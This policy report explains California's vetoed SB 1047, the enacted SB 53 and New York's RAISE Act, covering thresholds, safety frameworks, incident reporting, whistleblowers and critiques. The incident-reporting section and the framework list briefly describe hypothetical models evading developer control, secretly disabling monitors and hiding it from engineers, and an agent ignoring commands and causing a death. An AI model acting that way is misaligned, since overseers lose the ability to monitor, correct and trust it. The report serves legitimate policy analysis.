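SB 1047 would have been the first US law on frontier models. It would have required developers of the largest models to write and follow a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down, hire outside auditors, and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or similar harm. California's legislature passed the bill in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. He objected mainly that the bill regulated models based on their size rather than their use, although the law he signed in 2025 also regulates them based on size.

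### What the bill required

Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, introduced the bill in February 2024. The final text, the California State Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of computing power at average cloud prices. Training the trillion-parameter model in the first section takes 1.2 × 10^26 operations, or about 83 million hours on one H100 chip. The bill would cover that model if an hour cost $2, for a total of $167 million, but not if an hour cost $1, for a total of $83 million.

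The duties concerned "critical harms", which included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. The same thresholds applied to harm caused by a model acting largely on its own, if the same conduct by a human would have been a crime. The definition excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could easily find elsewhere.

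| Stage | What the developer had to do |
|---|---|
| Before training | Protect the model against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down, and publish a safety protocol (with redactions) |
| Before use or release | Test whether the model could cause or enable a critical harm, record the tests in enough detail for others to repeat them, and add safeguards |
| Every year | Review the protocol, send the attorney general a signed statement of compliance and, from 2026, hire an independent auditor |
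| After a safety incident | Report to the attorney general within 72 hours |

The protocol resembled the safety frameworks that companies had promised in Seoul that May. It had to state when the developer would shut a model down and be specific enough for an outsider to check whether the developer had followed it. Incidents included the theft of a model's weights, a critical failure of controls, and a model acting without a user's request, if the event demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm.

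The bill went further than the Seoul promises by making developers legally responsible for the result. They would have had to take reasonable care to prevent critical harms, the same flexible standard that Colorado had just adopted for discrimination. A court would have considered how good the developer's protocol was, whether the developer had followed it, how it compared with rivals' protocols, and how thoroughly the developer had investigated the risks. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could not have released the model, or used it internally except for training, testing and legal compliance.

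The attorney general could have sued for damages, or asked a court to order compliance before any harm occurred. Civil penalties for developers mostly depended on actual harm or an imminent threat to public safety. They were capped at 10% of the cost of the model's training compute for a first violation and 30% for later ones, or about $17 million and $50 million for the $167 million model. For a company of Google's size, the EU's cap of 3% of worldwide turnover is far higher.

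The bill would also have protected employees who reported dangers and required cloud providers to identify customers renting enough computing power to train a covered model. It included plans for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups.

### The August amendments

Earlier versions of the bill gave the state more power. They would have created a Frontier Model Division to receive developers' safety plans, issue guidance and, from 2027, change the definition of a covered model. Company officers would have had to certify, under penalty of perjury, how serious a model's potential harms were and how likely the developer's safety protocol was to fail.

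Andreessen Horowitz (2024), a venture capital firm with investments in nearly 100 AI companies, objected to both provisions. It argued that the division would have too much discretion, and that officers who had to judge uncertain dangers might be prosecuted for perjury if they left one out, so their lawyers would list every imaginable risk. The firm overstated the risk of prosecution, because perjury requires a wilful falsehood, but long defensive lists would have made the certificates less useful to the state.

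Wiener changed both provisions on 15 August, when the bill passed the Assembly's appropriations committee. The Los Angeles Times' *This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears* (2024) reported that he dropped the division and the perjury penalty, and that developers would send their safety plans to the attorney general. A company that lied about its protocol could still face a civil suit. The final text also exempted the unredacted protocols and audit reports from public records requests, which removed another of Andreessen Horowitz's complaints.

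The amended bill kept some state oversight. The existing Government Operations Agency would have updated the compute threshold and written binding rules for auditors, subject to approval by a new nine-member Board of Frontier Models. Russell Wald of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI told the Los Angeles Times that the changes were "more about optics than substance" and ignored universities and open-source developers. His criticism is too harsh on the perjury change, which removed the bill's only criminal penalty, but the amendments left the question of open models largely unresolved.

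### Who voted for it and who fought it

The Senate passed an earlier version 32–1 in May, according to LegiScan's *Votes*. The Assembly passed the amended bill 49–15 on 28 August, according to *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, and the Senate approved it 29–9 the next day. (FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* lists 48 Assembly votes for the bill, possibly because members can change their votes after the count.) Overriding a veto takes 54 of the Assembly's 80 votes, more than the bill had received there, and the legislature did not try.

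OpenAI, Meta, Google, investors and trade groups opposed the bill. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, warned that it could slow innovation and drive talent out of California. Wiener replied that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). Meta told Wiener that the bill would make California a worse place to develop AI, ThePrint reported.

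Eight California Democrats in Congress also asked Newsom to veto the bill: Zoe Lofgren, Anna Eshoo, Ro Khanna, Scott Peters, Tony Cárdenas, Ami Bera, Nanette Barragán and Lou Correa. They acknowledged that members of Congress do not usually comment on state bills. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, criticised the bill separately.

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited AI researchers, were among the bill's supporters. In a letter with the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig, they called it "the bare minimum for effective regulation" (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*, 2024). Elon Musk, whose company xAI later sued Colorado over its AI law, also endorsed the bill on X (JURIST, *California governor vetoes AI regulation bill for over-breadth*, 2024).

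Anthropic came closer to supporting the bill than any other large developer. In July it offered to support it if Wiener made certain changes, and he made about half of them. In a letter to Newsom on 21 August, Anthropic (2024) concluded that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs" but added that it was not certain. It valued the requirement that companies adopt a safety plan and be honest about it, since nothing prevented a company from misleading the public about its tests. It also welcomed the link between a developer's liability and the quality of its plan. It still worried most that the state might use audits or court orders to dictate methods when nobody yet knew which ones worked.

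### Were the risks hypothetical?

Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, opened the congressional campaign against the bill with a letter to Wiener on 7 August (House Science Committee, 2024). She wrote that there was little scientific evidence that advanced models could cause mass casualties, while deepfakes, misinformation and discrimination were already doing damage. She also objected that the bill relied on tests and federal guidance that did not yet exist.

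Wiener (2024), in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, answered that he was concerned with new pathogens and attacks on the power grid, dangers that OpenAI and Anthropic had themselves identified. For existing harms, he pointed to bills on deepfakes, discrimination and election misinformation that the legislature was also considering. The federal standards institute had also published draft guidance on misuse of large models. In any case, the bill's final text required developers only to consider such guidance.

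Lofgren was right that the evidence in 2024 consisted mainly of forecasts and early tests. Anthropic, for example, expected serious misuse to become possible within perhaps one to three years. But a law meant to prevent a first catastrophe has to rely on that kind of evidence. Her point about immature tests is stronger, though a company can still publish and follow a safety plan without a perfect way to measure danger. It is much harder to decide whether a model poses an "unreasonable risk" when experts disagree about the tests, and the bill would have made that decision a condition of release.

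### Who answers for an open-weight model?

The most bitter dispute was over open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights so that anyone can download, run and alter the model. Meta's Llama was the best-known example. Start-ups and researchers build on these models because they cannot afford to train their own. But users can also remove the safeguards, and the developer cannot recall copies that have already been downloaded.

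Critics said the bill would make the original developer liable for what others did with its model. Mark Surman, the president of Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, compared this to blaming a producer of raw materials for a dangerous product made from them. In Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024), he said a developer could test a model properly and still be liable after someone else altered it. Lofgren expected companies to stop releasing open models, and said no entrepreneur would build on a system that its developer could switch off at any time.

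The point about shutdowns was mistaken, because the bill required developers to be able to shut down only the copies they controlled. Meta would have had no duty to disable a copy of Llama on someone else's computer. A company that altered a covered model would have taken over the developer's duties only if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million on the further training, so a start-up making smaller changes would have had none of those duties.

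But below that limit, the original developer remained responsible for altered copies. Suppose Meta releases a covered model, and a criminal group spends $10,000 removing its safeguards and then uses it to disable a power grid. Meta would have been liable only if the attorney general showed that it had failed to take reasonable care. Careful testing would have been a strong defence, but Surman was right that it would not have guaranteed protection, because the bill called the listed factors "relevant but not conclusive".

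The bill also required the developer to test for such alterations before release. If Meta had found that anyone could cheaply turn its model into an effective tool for attacks, it might have had to keep the weights private. A company that offered the same model only through its own website could monitor users, add filters and block suspicious accounts. The bill would therefore have restricted open developers more, even though its text treated both the same. Because a published model cannot be recalled, any law that makes developers answer for foreseeable misuse will put open developers at this disadvantage.

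The bill's immediate impact would have been small. Llama 3.1, which Meta released in July 2024, was well below the main threshold. Andreessen Horowitz counted it among at least three models that already exceeded a threshold in the bill, but that threshold, 3 × 10^25 operations, applied only to further training of a model that was already covered. The firm also noted that many AI start-ups had raised over $100 million, but the bill counted the cost of computing power for a single model, which is usually far less than a company's total funding.

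### Did the matter belong to Washington?

OpenAI (2024) said it supported federal regulation. Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) made a fuller case for it in a letter to the Assembly's speaker, which still opposed the bill after it was amended. They wrote that they had defended California's privacy and clean-air laws against federal preemption, but that AI affected national security and competition with China, and only the federal government could negotiate with other countries. They also pointed out that if someone published a dangerous model in another state, Californians could still download it.

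Wiener replied that, apart from the TikTok ban, Congress had passed no major technology law since the days of floppy disks. He said companies could not avoid the bill's duties by moving, because the duties applied to anyone doing business in California. Andreessen Horowitz had noted that the bill did not contain that condition, and the final text doesn't either. Wiener could easily have added it, and a court might have interpreted the law as including it.

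A federal law would have been better in principle. Anthropic accepted this but doubted that Congress would act in time. More than two years later, Congress still has not passed a law on frontier models. Lofgren and Khanna told Mission Local in 2026 that they did not regret their opposition, and Khanna said he still preferred federal regulation.

### The veto message

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, rejected some of the opponents' main arguments. He wrote on 29 September that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and that a state law "may well be warranted" if Congress did nothing. He wanted developers to adopt safety protocols and bad actors to face serious, enforceable consequences. But he also sided with the critics in places, and repeated Lofgren's phrase "guard against demonstrable risks to public safety" word for word, which suggests his office had studied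 her letters.

Governor Gavin Newsom gave two main reasons for his veto. He argued that the bill could give the public a false sense of security, because it covered only the largest and most expensive models, while smaller, specialised ones might become just as dangerous. He also objected that it ignored how people used a model, including whether it made critical decisions or handled sensitive data, and imposed "stringent standards" on even the most basic functions of a large system.

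The argument about smaller models is stronger now than it was in 2024, because training compute has become a weaker guide to a model's abilities. Under SB 1047, the Government Operations Agency could have lowered the threshold for training operations but not the $100 million minimum, so a dangerous model that cost less to train would have stayed outside the law. But that is a reason to cover more models, and the veto left all of them uncovered.

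Regulating AI by how it is used suits a law like Colorado's, where the danger depends on whether a program ranks job applicants or recommends films, but it works poorly for catastrophic risk. A chatbot that plans meals may also be able to help design a pathogen, and someone who wants that help will not declare a high-risk use. SB 1047 left ordinary uses such as meal planning unregulated and required the developer to test whether its model could cause critical harms and to limit that risk, whatever customers did with the model.

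Newsom's reasoning fits even less well with SB 53, the frontier law he signed a year later. It too selects models by their training compute and places its heaviest duties on large companies, so it has the same gap for small models, and its requirements depend no more on how people use a model. It is also harder to update, although Newsom had called adaptability "critical". A state agency could have changed SB 1047's compute threshold every year, but the legislature has to change SB 53's. Two weeks after signing SB 53, Newsom vetoed SB 7, which would have regulated a particular use of AI, the management of workers.

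SB 53, the later frontier bill, demands less of developers than SB 1047 did. In *SB 53* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called the new bill a "light-touch approach" focused on transparency. As enacted, it omits SB 1047's duty of reasonable care, bar on releasing risky models, required shutdown capability and mandatory audits. Newsom signed it, which suggests that he objected more to these duties than to how SB 1047 selected models, though his veto message emphasized the selection.

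After the veto, Newsom acted on his demand for better evidence by convening a group of experts on frontier models. The group published its final report in June 2025, and Wiener then used its recommendations as the basis for SB 53.

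## What does California's SB 53 require of frontier developers?

SB 53 requires the largest AI developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and then follow it. All frontier developers must publish basic facts about each new model and report certain incidents to the state, and they may not punish safety staff who report dangers. The law sets no safety standards for models and gives the state no power to stop a release. Governor Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, a year after he vetoed SB 1047, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

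### The report Newsom commissioned

In September 2024 Newsom asked three experts how California should regulate the most capable models: the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. Their working group published a draft in March 2025, received more than 60 comments, and released the final version on 17 June as *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). The report doesn't endorse any particular bill.

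The report starts from what an international panel of scientists had called the "evidence dilemma". Legislators who act early may pass useless or unnecessary rules, but if they wait for proof, they may be too late. Bommasani and colleagues recommend rules that produce evidence by making developers share what they know about their models, since they know more than anyone else. The state can then use that information to decide whether stricter rules are necessary.

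The working group supported this with two historical cases. Tobacco companies confirmed the harm of smoking in their own research while telling the public that the science was uncertain, and oil companies did much the same with their climate models. The group did not accuse AI companies of similar motives, but it found them secretive. In a 2024 index of 14 developers, the average score for openness about reducing risks was 31%. Disclosure should also be fairly cheap, because companies already produce much of this information for themselves.

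The working group did not think disclosure was enough, since a company can publish a misleading account. It called its approach "trust but verify" and wanted outsiders to check what companies say. It proposed legal protection for independent researchers who test models, because many companies' terms of service forbid such tests. For incident reports, it advised a narrow definition at first, so that important reports would not get lost among trivial ones. It also warned against setting thresholds by company size, or by training compute alone.

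Senator Scott Wiener had already introduced SB 53 by then. On 9 July he announced amendments that drew on the report, according to *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, from his office. The final law follows the report on disclosure, incident reports and whistleblowers, but it doesn't protect independent researchers, and it uses both of the thresholds the report had doubts about. Combining them solves part of the problem, because a supermarket chain with billions in revenue stays outside the law unless it trains an enormous model of its own. But a small company with a dangerous model has few duties or none.

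### Which developers and risks the law covers

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A foundation model learns from broad data, produces general output and can adapt to many different tasks. The operation count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or other major changes by the developer. A company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts training a frontier model. It is a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

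A start-up that makes small changes to someone else's frontier model is probably not a frontier developer, because the definition refers to the computing power the company itself has used or intends to use. It is less clear whether the original developer has any duties for the altered version. Business groups asked the legislature to rule out such duties, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, but the final text doesn't address the question.

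Most duties concern catastrophic risk, and its definition has two parts that must both apply. The first is the scale of the harm: a single incident has to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause property damage of over $1 billion. The second is what the model does in that incident:

- It gives expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
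- It carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

Some summaries, including one by the Future of Privacy Forum, list the scale of harm and these three kinds of behaviour as alternatives, which makes the definition look much broader than it is. If criminals use a model in a power grid attack that causes $2 billion in damage, but direct each step themselves, the attack probably falls outside the definition. The definition also excludes falls in share prices, lawful activity of the federal government, and harm from information that people could find elsewhere in similar form.

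### The frontier AI framework

A large frontier developer must write a frontier AI framework, publish it on its website and comply with it. The framework has to describe how the company handles ten matters:

1. Using national, international and industry standards
2. Setting thresholds at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk, and testing for them
3. Applying safeguards based on the test results
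4. Reviewing tests and safeguards before it releases a model or uses it extensively itself
5. Using outside parties to assess risks and safeguards
6. Updating the framework, and deciding when a modified model needs a new report
7. Protecting unreleased model weights against theft and tampering
8. Identifying and responding to critical safety incidents
9. Making sure its own staff follow the framework
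10. Managing risks from its internal use of models, including models that get around oversight

The law makes these arrangements binding, though it doesn't specify how good any of them must be. Suppose a company promises in its framework that outside biologists will test every new model before release. If it skips the test to meet a launch date, the attorney general can seek a penalty, even if the model turns out to be harmless. Under the Seoul commitments of 2024, the same company would have risked only bad publicity.

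The company must review its framework at least once a year. It can change the framework at any time if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. A company could therefore drop a promise to pause development, as Anthropic did with its own policy in February 2026, and still comply with SB 53 by explaining why. The law is unclear on whether a company may act on the new version before publishing it.

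### Reports to the public and the state

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified one. The report must give the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses, and any restrictions on use. A large frontier developer must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk and their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and other steps it took under its framework. Companies that already publish this information in a system card, the technical document that usually accompanies a new model, don't need a separate report.

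Developers may black out passages to protect trade secrets, security or public safety. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years.

A model that a company uses only internally needs no transparency report, although it can be dangerous before release. Bommasani and colleagues noted that biosecurity rules cover work inside laboratories for the same reason. SB 53 therefore requires large frontier developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The summaries are confidential and due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses and reports to the office in writing. Business groups called quarterly reports unnecessary and worried that hackers or foreign governments might steal them. A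 more basic weakness is that the law requires summaries of whatever assessments a company makes but doesn't specify how often or how thoroughly it must make them.

The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how a company manages it. Large frontier developers may not make such statements about whether they follow their frameworks. The law exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time. The ban addresses a gap that Anthropic pointed out in its 2024 letter on SB 1047.

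### Incidents a developer must report

All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents involving their frontier models to the Office of Emergency Services. There are four categories:

| Category in the law | Example that would count | Example that probably would not count under this category |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to, modification of or theft of model weights that "results in death or bodily injury" | A gang steals the weights and uses the model in an attack on a hospital that injures patients | A spy copies the weights, and nobody gets hurt |
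| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised | A model gives expert help with a pathogen that kills 60 people | A model gives the same help, and the pathogen kills 20 people |
| Loss of control of a model "causing death or bodily injury" | An agent ignores its developer's commands and disables medical equipment, and a patient dies | An agent ignores its developer's commands and destroys $10 million worth of data |
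| A model "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to subvert its controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | During ordinary work, a model with dangerous hacking skills secretly disables its monitor and conceals this from engineers | A model does the same in a test that researchers designed to provoke it |

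Only the fourth category can apply when nobody has suffered harm. The EU's Code of Practice is stricter on stolen weights, because its five-day deadline applies whether or not anyone gets hurt.

A developer must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must also alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The law doesn't define "discover", as Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence* points out, so a company that takes weeks to understand strange behaviour by its model may argue that the reporting period started later. Business groups complained that 15 days may be too short to establish the facts. The law partly addresses this by requiring the first report to include only the date, a short description, the reason the event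 qualifies and whether it involved internal use. The developer can amend the report later.

Members of the public can also report incidents, but the office has to review only the developers' reports. Those reports are exempt from public records requests, though the office and the attorney general may share them with the legislature, the governor, other state agencies or the federal government. From January 2027, the office must produce a yearly summary that names no companies. If a federal reporting rule is at least as strict, the office can let developers follow it instead.

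### Employees who report dangers

SB 53 protects "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A frontier developer may not stop them from reporting concerns to the attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a covered colleague with the power to investigate, or punish them for doing so. To be protected, the employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken SB 53 or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public because of a catastrophic risk.

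Large frontier developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel. They must give monthly updates to the person who made the report and quarterly updates to officers and directors, except those whom the report accuses.

An employee who suffers retaliation can sue. The employee must show that the report probably contributed to the dismissal or other punishment. The company then has to prove, by the higher standard of "clear and convincing" evidence, that it would have taken the same action without the report. Courts can order the company to stop retaliating while the case continues and to pay the employee's legal fees if the employee wins.

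The law's whistleblower protections are strong but cover few people. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, objects that they exclude contractors, consultants, outside auditors and most of a company's staff. She also considers the threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage far too high, and notes that the law doesn't specify back pay or damages.

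The threshold matters less than Luskin suggests, because a covered employee can report any breach of SB 53 without showing that it might cause a catastrophe. Other employees keep their rights under California's general whistleblower law, which protects people who report legal violations. An engineer outside the safety team would therefore have some protection for revealing that the company ignored its framework, but anyone who reveals a serious danger that breaks no rule might have none. The 2025 report had specifically suggested covering such cases. Excluding contractors is harder to defend, since developers rely on outside testers to find dangerous behaviour in their models.

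### Penalties and the yearly review

The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, depending on how serious it is. Nobody else can sue a developer for breaking its framework or failing to file a report, though employees can sue over retaliation. For a company with $2 billion in annual revenue, $1 million is 0.05% of revenue, while the EU's maximum fine of 3% would be $60 million. Fines for repeated violations could add up, but a large developer would probably worry more about the publicity of a lawsuit than about the fine.

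The penalty clause applies only to large frontier developers. Smaller frontier developers must publish transparency reports and report incidents, but the Act sets no fine for failing to do so.

By January 2027, and every year after, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. It must consider international standards, whether a company can tell in advance that the law will apply to it, and whether outsiders can verify this. Only the legislature can make the changes. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* warns that the fixed compute threshold will go out of date, because algorithms often become twice as efficient in 16 months. At that rate, after four years a developer could use an eighth as many operations to match a model trained with 10^26, and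 would then have no duties under the law.

SB 53 also blocks cities and counties from making their own rules on catastrophic risk from frontier developers. It revives the plan for CalCompute, the public computing cluster proposed in SB 1047, but only if the legislature funds it.

### Two developers compared

Suppose two companies each release a model trained with 1.2 × 10^26 operations. Last year one had revenue of $400 million and the other $2 billion.

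| Duty | $400 million developer | $2 billion developer |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a frontier AI framework, follow it and review it yearly | No | Yes |
| Publish a transparency report with basic facts about the model | Yes | Yes |
| Add summaries of risk assessments and of outside evaluators' involvement | No | Yes |
| Send the state summaries of risk from internal use | No | Yes |
| Avoid false statements about catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes |
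| Avoid false statements about following its framework | No | Yes |
| Report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or alert an authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Yes | Yes |
| Inform covered employees of their rights and not retaliate against them | Yes | Yes |
| Run an anonymous internal reporting channel | No | Yes |
| Maximum civil penalty under the Act | None | $1 million per violation |

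The smaller company could publish a framework voluntarily, but SB 53 would not require the company to follow it. The law would still prohibit the company from lying about how it manages catastrophic risk.

Its status can change without any change to its model. If another company with $200 million in revenue takes control of it, their combined revenue exceeds $500 million. If its own revenue rises to $600 million this year, it becomes a large frontier developer next January. Investment does not count as revenue, so a start-up could raise $5 billion, train one of the world's most capable models and have only the lighter duties until the January after its revenue passed $500 million.

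### What the late amendments removed

The bill was considerably stricter before it was amended in early September 2025. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the changes in an analysis for its 11 September hearing and said they were meant to address opponents' concerns.

| | Before the amendments | As enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum penalty | $10 million | $1 million |
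| Revenue above which the strictest duties apply | $100 million | $500 million |
| Independent audits | Required from 2030 | None |
| Changes to the definition of a covered developer | By the attorney general | By the legislature |
| Critical safety incidents | Some categories included events without actual harm | Those categories require actual harm |
| Contractors who report dangers | Protected | Not protected |
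| Assessments of risk from internal use | Public | Confidential summaries for the state |
| False statements | Banned | Banned unless made in good faith and reasonable |

Under the earlier text, the $400 million developer would have counted as large and faced penalties of up to $10 million. The amendments also added a few duties, including the yearly review of the framework. *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weaker text to technology industry lobbying. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups still opposed the bill unless it changed further. They called $1 million excessive for what might be a paperwork error and wanted to give companies at least 60 days to correct a violation.

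The 2025 report gives some support for requiring actual harm, since it recommended starting with a "tightly defined set of harms" to avoid too many reports. But the law covers so few companies that this is unlikely, and the bigger danger is that the state will receive almost no reports. A theft of model weights that injures nobody could reveal a great deal about a developer's security, but the state would learn of it only if the company volunteered the information or someone else reported it.

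### Is disclosure enough?

The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) makes the most detailed case against using SB 53 as a national model. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) calls the law a good first step but finds no systematic way to check whether companies comply. Enforcement depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The state also has no emergency powers, and a company that discovers a catastrophic risk in a model already on the market has no express duty to reduce it. ARI quotes Newsom as saying that the law "does a little, not enough".

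The group also objects that companies write their own standards. A developer could state in its framework that it does almost nothing about catastrophic risk because it considers the danger unimportant. Vague promises are a more realistic problem, since a large company would be embarrassed to publish such a statement. SB 53 gives companies a reason to be vague because it penalises them for breaking their commitments, and the attorney general has more to enforce when a company commits to specific tests and deadlines than when it promises "appropriate" measures.

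Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* similarly concludes that the law requires developers to disclose what they intend to do, but doesn't provide for verifying that they do it. It rates SB 53 on ten principles and finds that the law fully aligns with none of them. Some of these ratings are harsh, because SB 53 is a law on catastrophic risk and loses marks for omitting matters such as intellectual property in training data. California also already has a separate law on disclosing training data. The low mark for accountability is fairer, because the Act gives no agency the power to inspect a developer or test its models.

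The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, defends SB 53's focus on disclosure. It argues that rigid technical rules would be premature because researchers still lack agreed measures of dangerous behaviour, and that disclosure gives legislators the information to write better rules. It concedes that the reports could become a routine exercise that nobody learns from. Anthropic, which supported the bill, told legislators that without it, developers might cut back their safety work and disclosures to compete.

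The scientific uncertainty is a good reason not to write a particular test for biological weapons into law, since the test might be obsolete within a year, but it is a much weaker reason to leave companies' promises unchecked. An outsider can find out whether a company ran the tests it had promised, or whether its summary matches the results, without a settled theory of AI risk. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report whose writers include several contributors to the 2025 report, defends the law as a critical first step. It also recommends that California strengthen outside evaluation and ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

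Wiener, too, sees the audit requirement missing from SB 53 as work still to be done. In February 2026 he predicted that it could return under California's next governor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026).

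## What did New York and Illinois add to the California model?

Both states copied most of SB 53, including its main definitions and the ten matters a frontier AI framework must cover. New York added a 72-hour deadline for incident reports and an office that can write further rules. Illinois set the same deadline and became the first state to require a yearly independent audit. New York's legislature originally passed a much stricter version that banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk, but the ban was dropped in negotiations with Governor Kathy Hochul.

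### New York's law before and after the amendment

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, three months before California enacted SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on 19 December after agreeing with legislators on a chapter amendment, and she signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendment replaced the original text with one based largely on SB 53.

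The June version is the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), and the final one is the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*.

| | Passed in June 2025 | Signed in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies with the main duties | Those that spent over $100 million on computing power to train frontier models | Frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue |
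| Smaller frontier developers | No duties | Transparency reports and incident reports |
| Harm to people that counts | 100 or more deaths or serious injuries | More than 50 |
| Release of a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Banned | Not banned |
| Safeguards | "Appropriate" ones required | Those the company's framework promises |
| Deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
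| Court orders against a developer | Available to the attorney general | Not mentioned |
| Start | 90 days after becoming law | 1 January 2027 |

The revenue test changes who has to follow the strictest rules. The two developers in the last section have revenues of $400 million and $2 billion. At $2 per chip-hour, each would have spent $167 million on training its model, so the June version would have treated them alike. Under the final version, only the one with $2 billion in revenue has to publish a framework and follow it. The new test can also cover companies that the old one would have missed, such as one with billions in revenue that trains a similar model for $90 million because computing power has become cheaper.

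The June version also covered distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. A model distilled from a frontier model counted as a frontier model if its training cost more than $5 million. This addressed a weakness of compute thresholds, because a distilled model can be far more capable than you would expect from its training compute. The final version dropped the clause.

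New York kept the 72-hour deadline but applied it to fewer events. The June version required a developer to report a theft of model weights, even if it hurt nobody, when the theft provided demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The final version uses California's four categories, which don't cover such a theft.

The June version was due to take effect 90 days after it became law, so it seems to have been in force for about a week from 19 March before the amendment moved the start to 2027.

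### What happened to the ban on risky releases?

The June version stated that a large developer "shall not deploy a frontier model" if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. "Deploy" included the company's own use of the model, except for training, evaluation and legal compliance. The attorney general could have asked a court to stop a release that broke this rule.

The law no longer has an equivalent provision. A large developer's framework now has to describe how the company reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to release a model. If the company carries out this review, finds a grave danger and releases the model anyway, it has still complied with the law unless its framework promised not to release such a model. If it breaks that promise, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation. As in California, the company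 could avoid breaking the promise by weakening it before the release and publishing its reasons.

The amendment's statement of purpose still mentions developers "taking due care" in proportion to foreseeable risks, but no section requires it. The only ban on release left in the law is administrative. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share of the regulator's costs.

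California had made the same change between SB 1047 and SB 53. As with SB 1047, regulators would often have struggled to decide which risks were unreasonable, but some cases would have been clear. The ban mattered most for a developer whose own tests showed that its model could help kill hundreds of people, and by dropping the ban, New York gave up its means of stopping that developer.

### A regulator that can add rules

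New York's other additions mostly concern what the state learns and when. The 72-hour reporting period begins when a developer determines that a critical safety incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. A company therefore has less room to delay its report by continuing to investigate than it does under California's law, which counts from "discovery" but doesn't define the term.

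The reports go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, the state's bank and insurance regulator. The office can adopt rules to implement the law and consider new reporting and publication requirements, such as requiring companies to send it their frameworks or provide more information after an incident. This is potentially the most important difference from SB 53, because New York can ask companies for more without passing another law. But the power concerns information, so the office could hardly use it to bring back the ban on risky releases, and a rule that required audits might face a challenge in court.

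Large developers must renew their disclosure statements every two years, or sooner if the information changes. The statement lists the company's names and addresses, three contacts and its main owners, which for a privately held company means everyone with a stake of at least 5%. The office publishes a list of the companies that have filed, so outsiders will know which developers accept that the law covers them. A company that fails to file can be fined $1,000 a day, which is trivial for a business with over $500 million in revenue.

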